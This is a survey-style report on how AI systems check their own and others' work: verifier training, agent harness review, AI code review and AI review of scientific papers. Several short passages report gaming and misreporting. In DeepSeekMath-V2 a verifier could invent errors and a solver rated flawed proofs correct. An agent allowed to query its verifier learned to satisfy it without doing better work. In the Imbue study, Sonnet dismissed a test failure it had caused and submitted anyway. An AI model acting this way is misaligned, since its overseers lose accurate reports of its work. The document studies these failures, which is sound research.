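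Taking a majority vote among several checks hardly helped. If each check has a 40% chance of catching a subtle error, a majority of five checks will catch it only 32% of the time, while at least one of the five will catch it 92% of the time. But rejecting a proof after a single objection works only if the objections are usually sound. Huang and colleagues examined cases where models had rejected proofs that human graders had approved. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had correctly identified a serious error in 8 of its 10 cases, while Qwen3-30B-A3B had misunderstood the proof in 18 of its 20.

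A weaker verifier might therefore do better if another call confirms each objection. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* compared this two-part design with voting over as many as 64 complete checks. With the same token budget and limit on false rejections, the two-part design caught more wrong solutions. The comparison somewhat favors the two-part design, because the researchers picked the best settings for each budget after seeing the results, and that design had more settings to choose from.

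Repeated passes also can't supply an idea that the model lacks. Huang and Yang's pipeline failed on the sixth olympiad problem with all three models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's attempt relied on the false assumption that every tile in a grid lies entirely to the left or entirely to the right of the uncovered squares.

### Training a model to check itself

Developers can train a model to check better instead of adding more checks. Ma and colleagues used S²R to teach small models to solve a problem, judge the solution and try again if they judge it wrong, all within one response.

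The first step was to make several thousand training examples from each model's own attempts. Every example contained up to three wrong solutions, each followed by a check that detected the error, and then a right solution and a check that approved it. The training rewarded the model for reproducing the checks and the final solution but not the wrong attempts, so that it wouldn't learn to make mistakes.

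Reinforcement learning came next, in two versions. One gave the model +1 if its last solution was right and −1 if it was wrong, regardless of the earlier steps. The other scored every step, giving +1 for each correct solution or verdict and −1 for each wrong one. Ma and colleagues added this stage because Kumar and colleagues (2024) had found that models typically fail to learn valid self-correction from examples alone, but that reinforcement learning can improve it.

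The table shows percent accuracy on MATH500, using the version that rewards only the last solution. As a control, the researchers trained the same models on a similar number of ordinary long solutions from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview.

| Model | Before training | Trained on QwQ's solutions | Trained on checking and correcting | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 51.4 | 49.6 | 55.0 |
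| Qwen2-7B | 51.2 | 60.4 | 61.2 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.0 | 80.2 | 81.6 | 84.4 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained more than 30 points, but most of that gain didn't require special examples of checking. Training on QwQ's ordinary solutions brought it within 1.4 points of the same result, and worked better than the special examples for Llama-3.1-8B. Alibaba's instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 83.2%. The control suggests that S²R's explicit cycle of solutions and verdicts adds little to ordinary long reasoning. It doesn't show that checking is useless, because reasoning models such as QwQ also check their work as they go.

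Reinforcement learning on about 10,000 further problems then added 3 to 5 points. Afterward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B corrected more of its wrong first solutions and changed fewer of its right ones to wrong ones, so some of this gain came from better correction. But a reward for the last solution is just as high when the model gets the answer right the first time, and the final scores include both better correction and better first solutions.

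### Training the verifier and checking its criticisms

Because a proof can't be compared with an answer key the way a number can, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier model to judge proofs and then used it to train a solver. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The verifier read each proof, listed its problems and gave a score. Its reward was higher the closer this score came to the mathematicians' score.

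Under this reward, a verifier that gives a bad proof the right score gets full marks even if it invented the errors on its list. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues added a second model that checks whether the listed errors exist and whether they justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by this second model's rating, so inventing errors lowered the reward. The average rating of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The improvement may be somewhat overstated, because the same kind of rating was used in both the reward and the evaluation.

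The solver had a different problem. When it wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore rewarded it for the proof and for an honest assessment:

reward = 0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment) × (quality of its criticisms)

A model that writes a worthless proof and rates it perfect scores 0. If its assessment says that the proof fails and correctly explains why, it scores 0.24. A complete proof with an accurate assessment scores 1. Accurately assessing a failed proof therefore raises the score, but much less than solving the problem does, so the model does best if it finds and fixes its errors before it finishes.

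As the solver improved, its errors became harder for the verifier to find. Shao and colleagues responded by running many checks on each new proof, then using further model calls to test whether the reported errors were real. If enough of the checks that gave the lowest score passed this test, that score became the proof's label. They trained the next verifier on these labelled proofs. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced the human graders entirely.

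DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition on which the best human score was 90. Human experts graded these proofs. For each problem, the pipeline started with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, which took 4,096 checks in the first round. It then refined the best proofs until one passed all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds. This standard works only if checks rarely reject valid proofs. Even if each check had a 1% chance of rejecting a valid proof, the proof would fail at least one of 64 independent checks nearly half the time.

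Some of the improvement clearly came from better first answers. On 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school competition, the model's first attempts beat those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every area of mathematics tested. On harder olympiad problems, proofs improved further when the model could revise them up to seven times using its own assessments. However, DeepSeek's verifier graded both tests and had also supplied the reward in training, so the solver may have learned to satisfy that particular verifier. The contest scores are more reliable, but they reflect a better solver, a better verifier and a huge search, and nobody has separated their effects.

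### Adding tools to a trained verifier

*AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained only the verifier and gave every verifier the same first answers to review, so better first answers can't explain differences between verifiers.

Their verifier checks each solution in two directions. A forward pass breaks the solution into steps and tests whether each step follows from the one before. A backward pass starts from the answer and tests whether it satisfies every condition in the problem. Both passes can run Python code. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 15,000 successful checks and then used reinforcement learning on another 50,000 examples, with a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

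On Gaokao2023, a set of Chinese college-entrance problems, about 37% of the solver's first answers were right. After one review by the untrained Qwen3-4B and one revision, 64.9% were right. With the trained verifier, the figure was 75.6%. Repairs rose from 31.2% to 40.3% of all answers, and damage fell from 3.4% to 1.8%. On GSM8K, accuracy went from about 81% to 90.9% with the untrained verifier and 94.6% with the trained one. (On MATH500, the reported 84.2% doesn't fit the paper's own repair and damage rates, which imply 88.0%, compared with 80.0% for the untrained model.)

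Most of the gain on Gaokao2023 came from having Qwen3-4B review the answers at all, and the new method added another 11 points. Much of both gains may come from Qwen3-4B re-solving the problems, since it can probably solve many of them itself and its written criticism can pass the solution to a weaker solver. The paper doesn't compare the pipeline with Qwen3-4B answering alone.

The tools seem to account for less than half of the improvement. The verifier ran code only 1.6 times per check on average, and even without tools it did much better than the original model. Each full check took 8,349 tokens, compared with 2,560 for an ordinary one. Reviewing again added little, because the later revisions spoiled about as many answers as they fixed. Accuracy on Gaokao2023 was 76.6% after the second round and 76.4% after the third, and on GSM8K it fell from 94.6% to 94.1%.

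## What kind of checking helps agents on long tasks?

A verifier that can run Python can recompute a number in a solution. An agent working on a software repository leaves the verifier much more to check, such as a program, a server or a set of files. The agent may take dozens of steps to produce these, reading and editing files, running commands and reacting to the output. Its harness, the software that sets its instructions, tools, checks and stopping rules, can add a check at any step.

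The verifier can look at the finished work alone or also read the record of how the agent produced it. The record shows which parts the agent tested and which it only assumed were right. But the record is long, so reading it takes more compute, and it describes the task as the agent understood it.

A check can also break the work, which can't happen when a verifier only reads a solution. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Kimi-K2.7-Code, a coding model from Moonshot AI, had to set up a server that publishes two branches of a repository as web pages. When the server was ready, the harness prompted the model to test it the way a user would. The model pushed test text to both branches and the pages updated, but it left the text in place and failed the task. In a run without the extra check, it restored the required text and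 passed.

### Seventeen ways to check an agent's work

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues compared 17 ways of adding checks to a basic harness, using seven coding models: Qwen3.7-Max, Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro, DeepSeek V4-Flash, Kimi-K2.7-Code and MiniMax-M2.5. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench, where an agent does jobs such as configuring a server from the command line, and SWE-bench Verified, where it fixes real problems in open-source software. They chose about 30 tasks from each benchmark and planned three runs per model and task. Without added checks, the models averaged 55.1% on Terminal-Bench and 70.9% on SWE-bench Verified.

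The designs intervene at four points:

- Instructions at the start tell the agent to run its finished work the way a user would, instead of just rereading it.
- Reminders repeat this advice while the agent works, either after each edit or every third turn.
- Completion gates stop the agent when it tries to finish and tell it to inspect its changes, run tests or keep working.
- Independent review hands the work to a separate model in a fresh context. This verifier can run commands in the agent's workspace but may not change the work. It returns its findings to the agent, which revises once.

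The table gives the range of average gains in percentage points, and the cost as a multiple of the cost without added checks.

| Type of check | Designs | Gain, Terminal-Bench | Cost, Terminal-Bench | Gain, SWE-bench Verified | Cost, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 2 | 1.2 to 3.3 | 1.03–1.08× | −1.1 to 3.9 | 0.93–0.94× |
| Reminders | 3 | 3.5 to 5.4 | 0.90–1.12× | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.85–0.89× |
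| Completion gates | 8 | 0.7 to 6.0 | 1.60–1.76× for rejection | −0.5 to 6.2 | 1.48–1.56× for rejection |
| Independent review | 4 | 5.9 to 9.5 | 1.13–1.25× | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.00–1.04× |

Independent review produced the largest average gain on both benchmarks and cost little. It must add some cost, because it only adds work after the agent has finished. Chance differences in how much the agents spent before the review must have offset that cost in the lowest figure for SWE-bench Verified, which makes the review look free.

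The gates that reject the work without checking it are a useful comparison. When the agent tries to finish, the harness sends it a message that an automated check has found the task incomplete. This is equivalent to a verifier with 100% recall and a 100% false rejection rate. Even so, the best version, which also steps in when 80% of the time limit has passed, gained 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench and 6.2 on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 9.5 and 6.6 for the best reviews.

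On SWE-bench Verified, telling an agent to keep working was about as effective as telling it what was wrong. The real verifier's main advantage there was lower cost, probably because an agent can stop once the verifier approves its work. On Terminal-Bench, agents typically took 12 to 19 more steps after a blanket rejection.

The averages also depend heavily on particular models. Kimi-K2.7-Code gained 14 to 21 points from review on SWE-bench Verified. Without it, the average gain from the four review designs was only 1.9 to 4.8 points, less than the 6.7 points from the best blanket rejection. A single run changes a model's score by more than a percentage point, so small differences between models mean little. The researchers chose some of the SWE-bench tasks because the models had room to improve on them, so the gains would probably be smaller on the full benchmark.

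Instructions and reminders helped less but added almost no overhead. Without them, the models rarely tested their changes as they went. On Terminal-Bench, they ran a recognizable check before the next edit after only 6% to 14% of editing turns. When a reminder followed an edit, they ran such a check within two turns 58% to 72% of the time. But they didn't always check the right thing. After a reminder, Kimi-K2.7-Code confirmed that a document compiled without layout warnings, but didn't check that it had made only the word substitutions the task allowed.

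The researchers also tested the designs on 18 visual tasks, such as building a playable game. Human raters compared two versions by the same model, one with an added check and one without, and didn't know which was which. Versions with independent review won more often than they lost, by 13 to 24 percentage points depending on the design. For the other types of check, the margin was between −3 and +3 points. But the margins with review were 71 to 92 points for Qwen3.8-Max and averaged only 4 to 13 for the other six models.

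### What the verifier saw and how often it checked

Two of the four review designs gave the verifier only the task and the agent's changes, and the other two added the full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. Within each pair, one verifier wrote its checklist from the task alone, while the other also listed the agent's claims and tried to disprove them.

On Terminal-Bench, the designs with the full record gained 8.4 and 9.5 points, and those without it gained 5.9 and 6.9. The record may help more there because some of the work, such as starting a server, doesn't show up in a list of changed files. On SWE-bench Verified, the designs with the record gained 3.9 and 6.1 points, compared with 5.1 and 6.6 without it. Raters of the visual tasks also preferred the results of reviews done without the record. Since the record raised the verifier's cost by 29% to 43% on the two coding benchmarks,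 Zhang, Zhu and colleagues recommend giving the verifier only the task and the changes by default.

The choice of checklist mattered less than it appears from these gains, because the two designs started from different baselines. The design that gained 5.9 points started at 56.8% and finished at 62.7%, slightly ahead of the design that gained 6.9 points, which finished at 62.0%.

More reviews helped further on Terminal-Bench:

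| Review | Accuracy | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| One verifier, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| Two verifiers, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| Two rounds, one verifier | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| Four verifiers, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 |
| Up to four rounds, one verifier | 66.1% | $0.77 |

Most of the improvement from extra rounds came from the second round. It raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 59.5% to 70.2%, but lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code's from 60.7% to 58.3%. Using four verifiers cost less than running four rounds because the agent received all the verifiers' objections together and revised once.

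In one case, Qwen3.7-Max translated a program from COBOL, an old business programming language, into Python. Its own tests with valid and invalid transactions all passed. The verifier then tried a transaction that pushed an account balance below zero. The Python version wrote a minus sign, which the original program leaves out, so the record became one character too long. The agent reproduced the problem, corrected the number format and passed the final test. In a run without review, the same model had reported success but failed the test.

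A correct finding can also come too late. GLM-5.2 had to write a function that runs several jobs at once and lets them clean up if the user cancels. The verifier confirmed that the cleanup didn't finish, but the run reached its 45-minute limit before the agent had fixed the function.

### Why the gains are larger than in static review

These results look quite different from those for verifiers that could only read, which rarely beat the stronger model working alone. Here, one verifier, Qwen3.7-Plus, raised the average accuracy of seven agents by up to 9.5 points, although it costs less per token than six of them and is probably weaker than most of them.

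The most obvious explanation is that this verifier could run the code. A verifier doesn't have to be a better programmer than the agent to notice something like the extra character in the COBOL record, and the agent can confirm it by running the same test.

The verifiers also had different roles. Zhang and Shrestha's verifiers wrote the final answer, so they could replace a right answer that they had misjudged. Qwen3.7-Plus could only raise objections, and the agent that had done the work decided what to change.

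The baseline also left more room for improvement. An agent that seldom tests its changes, or stops with a plan instead of a finished job, can gain a lot from any prompt to continue. Qwen3.7-Max gained 15.5 points on Terminal-Bench when the harness only prompted it to recheck its work, the same gain as from the review design with the best average. Part of the gain from review should therefore be compared with what a single agent gains from a better harness.

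Zhang, Zhu and colleagues can't separate these explanations, because every independent verifier could run commands, worked in a fresh context and was a different model from the agent. They didn't test the agent's own model as a reviewer in a fresh context, or Qwen3.7-Plus doing the tasks alone. The study therefore supports independent review with tools, but doesn't show that the verifier has to be a different model.

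### The same model with evidence and ten attempts

Having a model check its own answers can also help when it has evidence to work with. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 on office and professional tasks, such as writing a financial memo or completing a spreadsheet. Each model attempted every task ten times, then verified its own attempts. When verifying, it could open the source files and run calculations, but it could not see reference answers or grading criteria.

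Voting works poorly on long tasks. In ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a set of banking, law and consulting tasks, 34% of the values that all attempts agreed on were wrong. Where the attempts disagreed, at least one had the right value 74% of the time, but the most common value was right only 47% of the time.

VeriHarness compares several attempts at a task and checks their disagreements and agreements separately. In the paper's example, the task is to report a company's revenue for 2025. Two attempts give 100 million from a draft report, a third gives 120 million from the final report, and all three label the figure as dollars. In one call, the model acts as a disagreement resolver. It checks the version history and finds that the final report replaced the draft. In another, it acts as a consensus challenger, looking for errors that all the attempts share, and finds from the source file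 that the currency is euros. In a third call, with a fresh context, the model reads both sets of findings, chooses the attempt with the fewest serious defects, and lists the changes the evidence supports.

Selecting an attempt this way raised the average score across five benchmarks by 4.4 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 4.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, compared with a single attempt. Revising the selected attempt increased the gains to 6.2 and 6.4 points. This method beat majority voting and every other selection method tested on all five benchmarks with both models. A verifier with the same files and tools, but without the separate checks or the written guidance on common errors, achieved only about half the gain from selection. The model therefore needed to know what to look for as well as have access to the evidence.

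That guidance consists of short descriptions of typical mistakes and how to test for them, such as checking that a growth rate covers the years in its label. People wrote the original set. When the system added to it by learning from graded failures on practice tasks, scores on new tasks rose by a further 6.8 points on one benchmark and 3.7 on another. Learning this way requires practice tasks with a grader, which many users won't have.

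Ten attempts are also expensive. The researchers spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts, or roughly $4 each, so a developer would pay around $40 per task before any checking. The comparison with the other selection methods is fair because they used the same ten attempts. Compared with a single attempt, though, the method gains about six points and costs more than ten times as much. The experiment shows that a useful check doesn't require a second model, but not whether a different model with the same evidence would have done better.

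### When the agent can consult its verifier

VeriHarness checks attempts after the agent has finished them. An agent that can consult its verifier while it works may learn to satisfy the verifier without improving the work. Lee, Kim and Park (2026) tested for this in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, using an agent that designs machine-learning models and explains its choices.

For example, the agent might claim that a person's income is important for predicting credit risk. The verifier removes income from the data, retrains the model and measures how far its accuracy drops. The explanation's score is basically the average drop in accuracy across all its claims.

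Scoring an agent by the average accuracy gain per claim rewards it for making fewer claims. Suppose it makes eight claims, of which two add 4 points of accuracy each and the other six add nothing. The average is 1 point. If the agent deletes those six claims, the average rises to 4, even though the model it designed hasn't changed.

An agent has no reason to do this if the verifier's score hardly affects which designs the search prefers. Lee and colleagues therefore measure the verifier's influence:

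pressure ratio = average of (weight × verifier's score) / standard deviation of the task score

In the researchers' earlier system, the ratio was between 0.007 and 0.089, so the lack of observed gaming was little evidence that the verifier was robust. They then raised the weight until the ratio exceeded 40. The agent still didn't shorten its lists of claims unless they explained the scoring rule and told it to make fewer claims. This is still only weak evidence of robustness, because the feedback to the agent never included the number of claims and each run lasted only 16 to 19 rounds.

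Letting the agent query the verifier had a clearer effect. In one condition, the agent could test the importance of features up to four times per round before submitting a design. On four of the six datasets, it then made fewer claims and a larger share of them passed. But the explanations became less faithful on held-out data, and this decline didn't appear in the scores available during the search.

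The evidence is preliminary. The study used one model, Upstage's Solar Pro 3, with three runs per condition, and the scoring method may explain some of the decline. Two runs of the same set-up could differ by a factor of 2.7 in the held-out score. Still, coding agents often rerun the same tests until they pass, so it makes sense to keep at least one check that the agent can't query.

### When acting on a review breaks correct code

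Even a legitimate objection can lead to a harmful revision. In *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), the AI company Imbue used one agent to write code, a second to review it and a third to act on the comments. The tasks, from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, were bug fixes and new features for two open-source projects, Ansible and qutebrowser. Each agent started in a fresh workspace without access to the others' conversations.

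In one case, Claude Opus correctly fixed how a web browser reads color percentages, and all tests passed. The reviewer asked only for additional tests. Claude Sonnet, the weaker model that acted on the review, wrote them but also rewrote the rounding calculation, which broke an existing test. Sonnet dismissed the failure as unrelated to its changes and submitted the code.

Across all the tasks, review made no statistically significant difference to the average score, and in more than 70% of trials the score didn't change at all. Some of those revisions still improved the code in ways the tests don't measure, such as preventing a function from repeating its setup every time it runs. Review consistently helped on one Ansible task, where the original code passed 22 of 23 tests and all four combinations of model and review format that Imbue tried raised this to 23.

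To test whether review damages correct solutions, Imbue took 15 that already passed every test. The reviewer raised issues in eight of them. Six were requests for more tests, and two concerned possible errors in the code. After revision, one of the 15 solutions no longer passed. Fifteen solutions are too few to estimate a damage rate, but the failure shows that a reviewer can be right about a weakness and still prompt a revision that breaks the code.

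Longer reviews led Sonnet to change more code, which gave it more chances to introduce errors. It changed 46 lines on average when it received full comments, which could exceed 6,000 characters, and 19 when it received only a summary. The averages for Opus were 11 and 9. In the worst case, Sonnet received full comments on a solution that passed 16 of 17 tests and restructured eight files, after which only eight tests passed. With the summary, it fixed the same three problems by changing four lines and broke nothing.

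Softer instructions prevented the worst failures. Imbue originally told the model to fix the issues in the review, then tried telling it to act only when it was confident or to skip anything it couldn't fix safely. With the new instructions, Sonnet made smaller changes and no longer caused large regressions. Opus, which had rarely gone beyond the review, behaved much as before. The exact wording didn't seem to matter. A model that may skip difficult issues will presumably also repair fewer of them, but Imbue doesn't report how many fewer.

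### How Anthropic reviews Claude Code

Anthropic uses agents to write, review and revise code on a much larger scale. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes how the company checks changes to Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude wrote about 90% of Claude Code's code.

Before an engineer proposes a change, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reviews the change in a fresh context. After the engineer submits it, automated tests run again, several agents look for bugs in parallel, and other agents vote on each reported bug. A separate review covers security. Unresolved findings from either review block the change. A classifier then estimates the risk and sets whether zero, one or two people must approve the change, although changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. Accepted changes go to Anthropic's staff first and then gradually to other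 users, so the team can withdraw a faulty one quickly.

The process relies on running code as well as reading it. *Code Review*, Anthropic's documentation for the version it sells to customers, describes agents that each look for a different kind of problem and a later step that checks their findings against the code's actual behavior. In *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, Osmani (2026) recommends end-to-end tests, which use a program as its users would; property tests, which check that a rule holds for many inputs; and differential tests, which compare the outputs of two versions. The comparison that exposed the COBOL error was a differential test.

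Anthropic also lets the agent disagree with its reviewers, much as the softer instructions in Imbue's experiment did. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes a command, /ship, that reviews a proposed change and fixes only the findings Claude judges valid. Claude treats comments from other companies' review tools as claims to check against the code.

Wang reports that the number of accepted changes more than doubled between June and September 2026, while the share that the team later had to reverse fell by more than 40%. Faster development therefore didn't bring a higher rate of reversals, but the review process may not be the reason. The post compares two periods rather than similar changes with and without the process, and the mix of changes or the quality of the code may also have changed between them. If the number of changes had exactly doubled and the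 reversal rate had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would still have reversed 20% more changes in total. The rate also excludes errors that nobody noticed and those that engineers fixed without reversing the change.

According to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a software developer's response to the post, the team does test changes to the reviewer itself. The team turns past incidents into test cases and adopts a new prompt, tool or model for the reviewer only if it improves the score on those cases. These tests compare versions of the reviewer, so they don't measure how much review adds to the rest of the process.

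The post also describes problems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and that a reviewer spent most of its effort on existing code. According to paddo, the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change.

All of the reviewing agents are Claude, so they may share blind spots. Paddo examined 51 cases in which Codex, Grok or Gemini reviewed a change that Claude had already reviewed. In 45 of them, the second model found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed, and in 29 it found a serious one, such as a refund that the program counted twice. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong.

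These counts come from one developer's logs, and a single large change accounts for 12 of the 29 serious cases. Some of the bugs entered the code after Claude's review, so Claude couldn't have caught them. Claude also reviewed at a medium effort setting. It didn't review the code a second time, so it's unknown how many of the same bugs another pass by Claude would have found.

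## In agentic review, does the model or the pipeline matter more?

A developer whose AI reviewer misses bugs can switch to a better model, or keep the model and change the pipeline: its instructions, tools or checks. Comparisons of finished products rarely show which change would help more, because the products usually differ in both model and pipeline.

### What would answer the question

A crossed design separates the two. Every model runs in every pipeline on the same items, as in *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a code review benchmark that runs each model in two harnesses. In one, the model reviews a change in a single call. In the other, it repeatedly criticizes and revises its own review. Each score in a crossed design has four parts:

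score = overall average + model effect + pipeline effect + interaction

The model effect is a model's average over all pipelines minus the overall average. The pipeline effect is calculated the same way, from a pipeline's average over all models. The interaction is the variation that these two effects don't explain, and it is large when a pipeline suits some models but not others.

Whether the model or the pipeline matters more depends on which models and pipelines are tested. Including one very weak model widens the spread across models, and including one badly designed pipeline does the same for pipelines. A finding that the model matters more therefore holds only for the range of models and pipelines tested.

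It also matters whether a study varies the solver's model or the verifier's. The solver's model determines how many errors there are and how hard they are to find, while the verifier's model determines how many of them it catches and how many right answers it rejects. Studies of models reviewing human-written scientific papers can vary only the verifier, while most comparisons of coding agents vary the solver. In Xiang and colleagues' code review experiment, the pass rate after review averaged 87.1% whichever model wrote the first program, but it was about 7 points higher when Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed than when GPT-5.5 did.

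### Six models in three review systems

The fullest crossed test of paper review comes from Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*. They compared three systems that can run on different models:

- A plain prompt asks the model to read the whole paper and list every issue.
- OpenAIReview, which the researchers also run as a public service, goes through the paper one passage at a time. The model checks each passage against its neighbors and a running summary of the paper's definitions and claims.
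- The open-source system coarse has one agent look at the whole paper and others review its sections in parallel, then filters and merges their comments.

They also tested Reviewer3, a commercial product that doesn't disclose its model.

For the main test, Gemini 3 Flash inserted errors into papers from eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. Some errors changed a sign or number in an equation, and others introduced a false claim, a gap in a proof or a flawed experiment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 filtered out edits that looked like typos or weren't really errors. One researcher then checked 40 of the remaining errors and judged 33 valid. A system got credit for an error only if it quoted the altered passage and explained what was wrong with it.

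The table shows recall, here the percentage of inserted errors that each combination found in 24 papers. All the models ran without extended reasoning.

| Model | Plain prompt | coarse | OpenAIReview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59.8 | – | 71.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.3 | – | 68.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 31.0 | 20.7 | 55.8 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 31.4 | 12.8 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31.4 | 18.2 | 45.4 |
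| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.7 | 12.3 | 33.0 |

Reviewer3 found 26.5% of the errors. The best configuration, OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5, missed more than a quarter of them. The plain prompt did better than coarse with every model that ran in all three systems.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the model matters more than the harness. Recall varied by 45 points across the six models with the plain prompt and by 39 points in OpenAIReview. Switching a model from the plain prompt to OpenAIReview raised its recall by 12 to 25 points. GPT-5.5 with a plain prompt found more errors than any of the four cheaper models did in OpenAIReview.

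Among the four cheaper models, though, the same table suggests that the pipeline matters more. The gap in recall between the best and worst of these models was 17 points with the plain prompt, 8 in coarse and 23 in OpenAIReview. For each model, the gap between the best and worst system was 21 to 40 points.

The following shares of the total variation (the squared differences from the average score) were calculated for this report from the published table; Nguyen and colleagues do not report them.

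| Part of the table | Model | System | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, plain prompt and OpenAIReview | 71% | 27% | 2% |
| Four cheaper models, all three systems | 17% | 77% | 6% |

The two rows are equally valid. A developer who can afford GPT-5.5 should probably switch to it first, while one limited to cheap models has more to gain from a better system. OpenAIReview also adds to the cost of a review. When the two leading models reviewed a set of conference papers, OpenAIReview cost $177, compared with $27 for the plain prompt.

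The pipeline's benefit also depends on the type of error. With GPT-5.5, OpenAIReview raised recall from 67% to 85% for flawed experiments, but only from 46% to 47% for small changes to equations, which a model can often spot without remembering the rest of the paper. On the three mathematics papers, the plain prompt did better, at 79% compared with 62%.

The interaction looks small in this test but was much larger in a second one. Nguyen and colleagues took papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences and measured how often a weak paper received more comments than a strong one, judging strength by citations, awards and review scores. Switching from the plain prompt to OpenAIReview raised this figure from 78% to 83% for GPT-5.5 but cut it from 80% to 60% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In OpenAIReview, DeepSeek wrote about 12 comments on strong papers and 14 on weak ones, so the number of comments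 did little to distinguish them. These estimates have margins of error of about 10 points either way, but a 20-point drop is hard to attribute to chance.

### One weak result can create the whole spread

An older study shows how much a single model can affect the answer. In *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, Zhang and Abernethy (2025) collected 245 papers that their authors had withdrawn because of a specific error. Five models, all from early 2025, could each list up to five problems per paper. A model scored a hit if two other model calls agreed that a problem it listed matched the authors' explanation for the withdrawal. Each model read the papers once as PDF files and once as LaTeX, the source text from which authors typeset mathematical papers.

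| Model | Hit rate, PDF | Hit rate, LaTeX |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 64.9% | 71.0% |
| o4-mini | 59.6% | 61.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.1% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.5% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.3% | 33.1% |

With PDFs, the models differed by 49 points, but by only 11 if Claude 3.7 Sonnet is excluded. Claude reported no problems in 65% of the PDFs, and its hit rate doubled when it received the source text. Zhang and Abernethy suspect that Anthropic's software for reading PDFs was partly to blame. If so, the pipeline around Claude caused part of the apparent difference between models.

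Another weakness of the study is that two of the models it tested, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also the judges, which favors them. Both had to agree on every hit, which limits the advantage either could gain.

### Why recall favors long lists

A system that reports only its most important concerns will have low recall if a paper contains many errors. Nguyen and colleagues' larger set of 74 papers had about 32 scored errors per paper. A system that writes eight comments, each about one error, can find at most a quarter of them. Reviewer3 averaged 7.4 comments on the conference papers. If it wrote about as many on the papers with inserted errors, its recall of 26.5% is close to the most that such a short list allows.

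Nguyen and colleagues give the same explanation for coarse's low recall, but it doesn't fit all the data. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, coarse wrote 18 comments per conference paper, while OpenAIReview wrote 13 with the same model. Yet coarse found only 21% of the inserted errors, compared with 56% for OpenAIReview. Unless coarse wrote far fewer comments on the papers with errors, it must have commented on the wrong things.

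*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) shows how much the choice of measure matters. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several models and two commercial tools, Reviewer3 and Refine.ink. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| System | Errors found | Comments | Comments per error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | 7.2 |
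| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | 10.7 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | 4.8 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | 4.2 |

Reviewer3 found the fewest errors but also made the fewest comments per error found. The remaining comments may also be correct, because the original papers had flaws that nobody counted. But an author has to read all 704 comments to benefit from the 66 useful ones.

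Pooling the models' reports has the same drawback, because the combined list includes every model's false alarms. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, the six models running in OpenAIReview together found 83.3% of the errors. That was 11.7 percentage points more than GPT-5.5 found alone, almost exactly the gain GPT-5.5 got from switching to OpenAIReview. The gain from pooling probably depends on using different models, because Litvak found that running the same model three times turned up no additional errors, while pooling all systems raised the total from 71 to 93.

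Neither a better model nor a better pipeline helped with the last seven of Litvak's errors. In all seven, Litvak had deleted information, such as a statement that the paper reported every measure the researchers had taken.

### What is known about false alarms

Nguyen and colleagues didn't measure false alarms in the error test, but users of their public service voted on 690 comments by Claude Opus 4.6, liking 407 and disliking 283. A language model sorted the disliked comments by likely reason and classed 109 as false alarms. These are 16% of the comments with votes, but users voted on only 2.5% of all comments, so the true rate could be quite different.

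Penalizing false alarms can reverse the ranking of models. *SciReview* (2026) is a benchmark in which experts inserted plausible conceptual errors into research texts. GPT-5.4 had the highest average recall, at 62%. Its score fell to 10% when a single false alarm disqualified a review, while Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 45%. Only the scoring rule changed between the two results; the pipelines stayed the same. Recall matters more to a team that has an expert check every comment, while the stricter score matters more when reviews automatically block papers or code.

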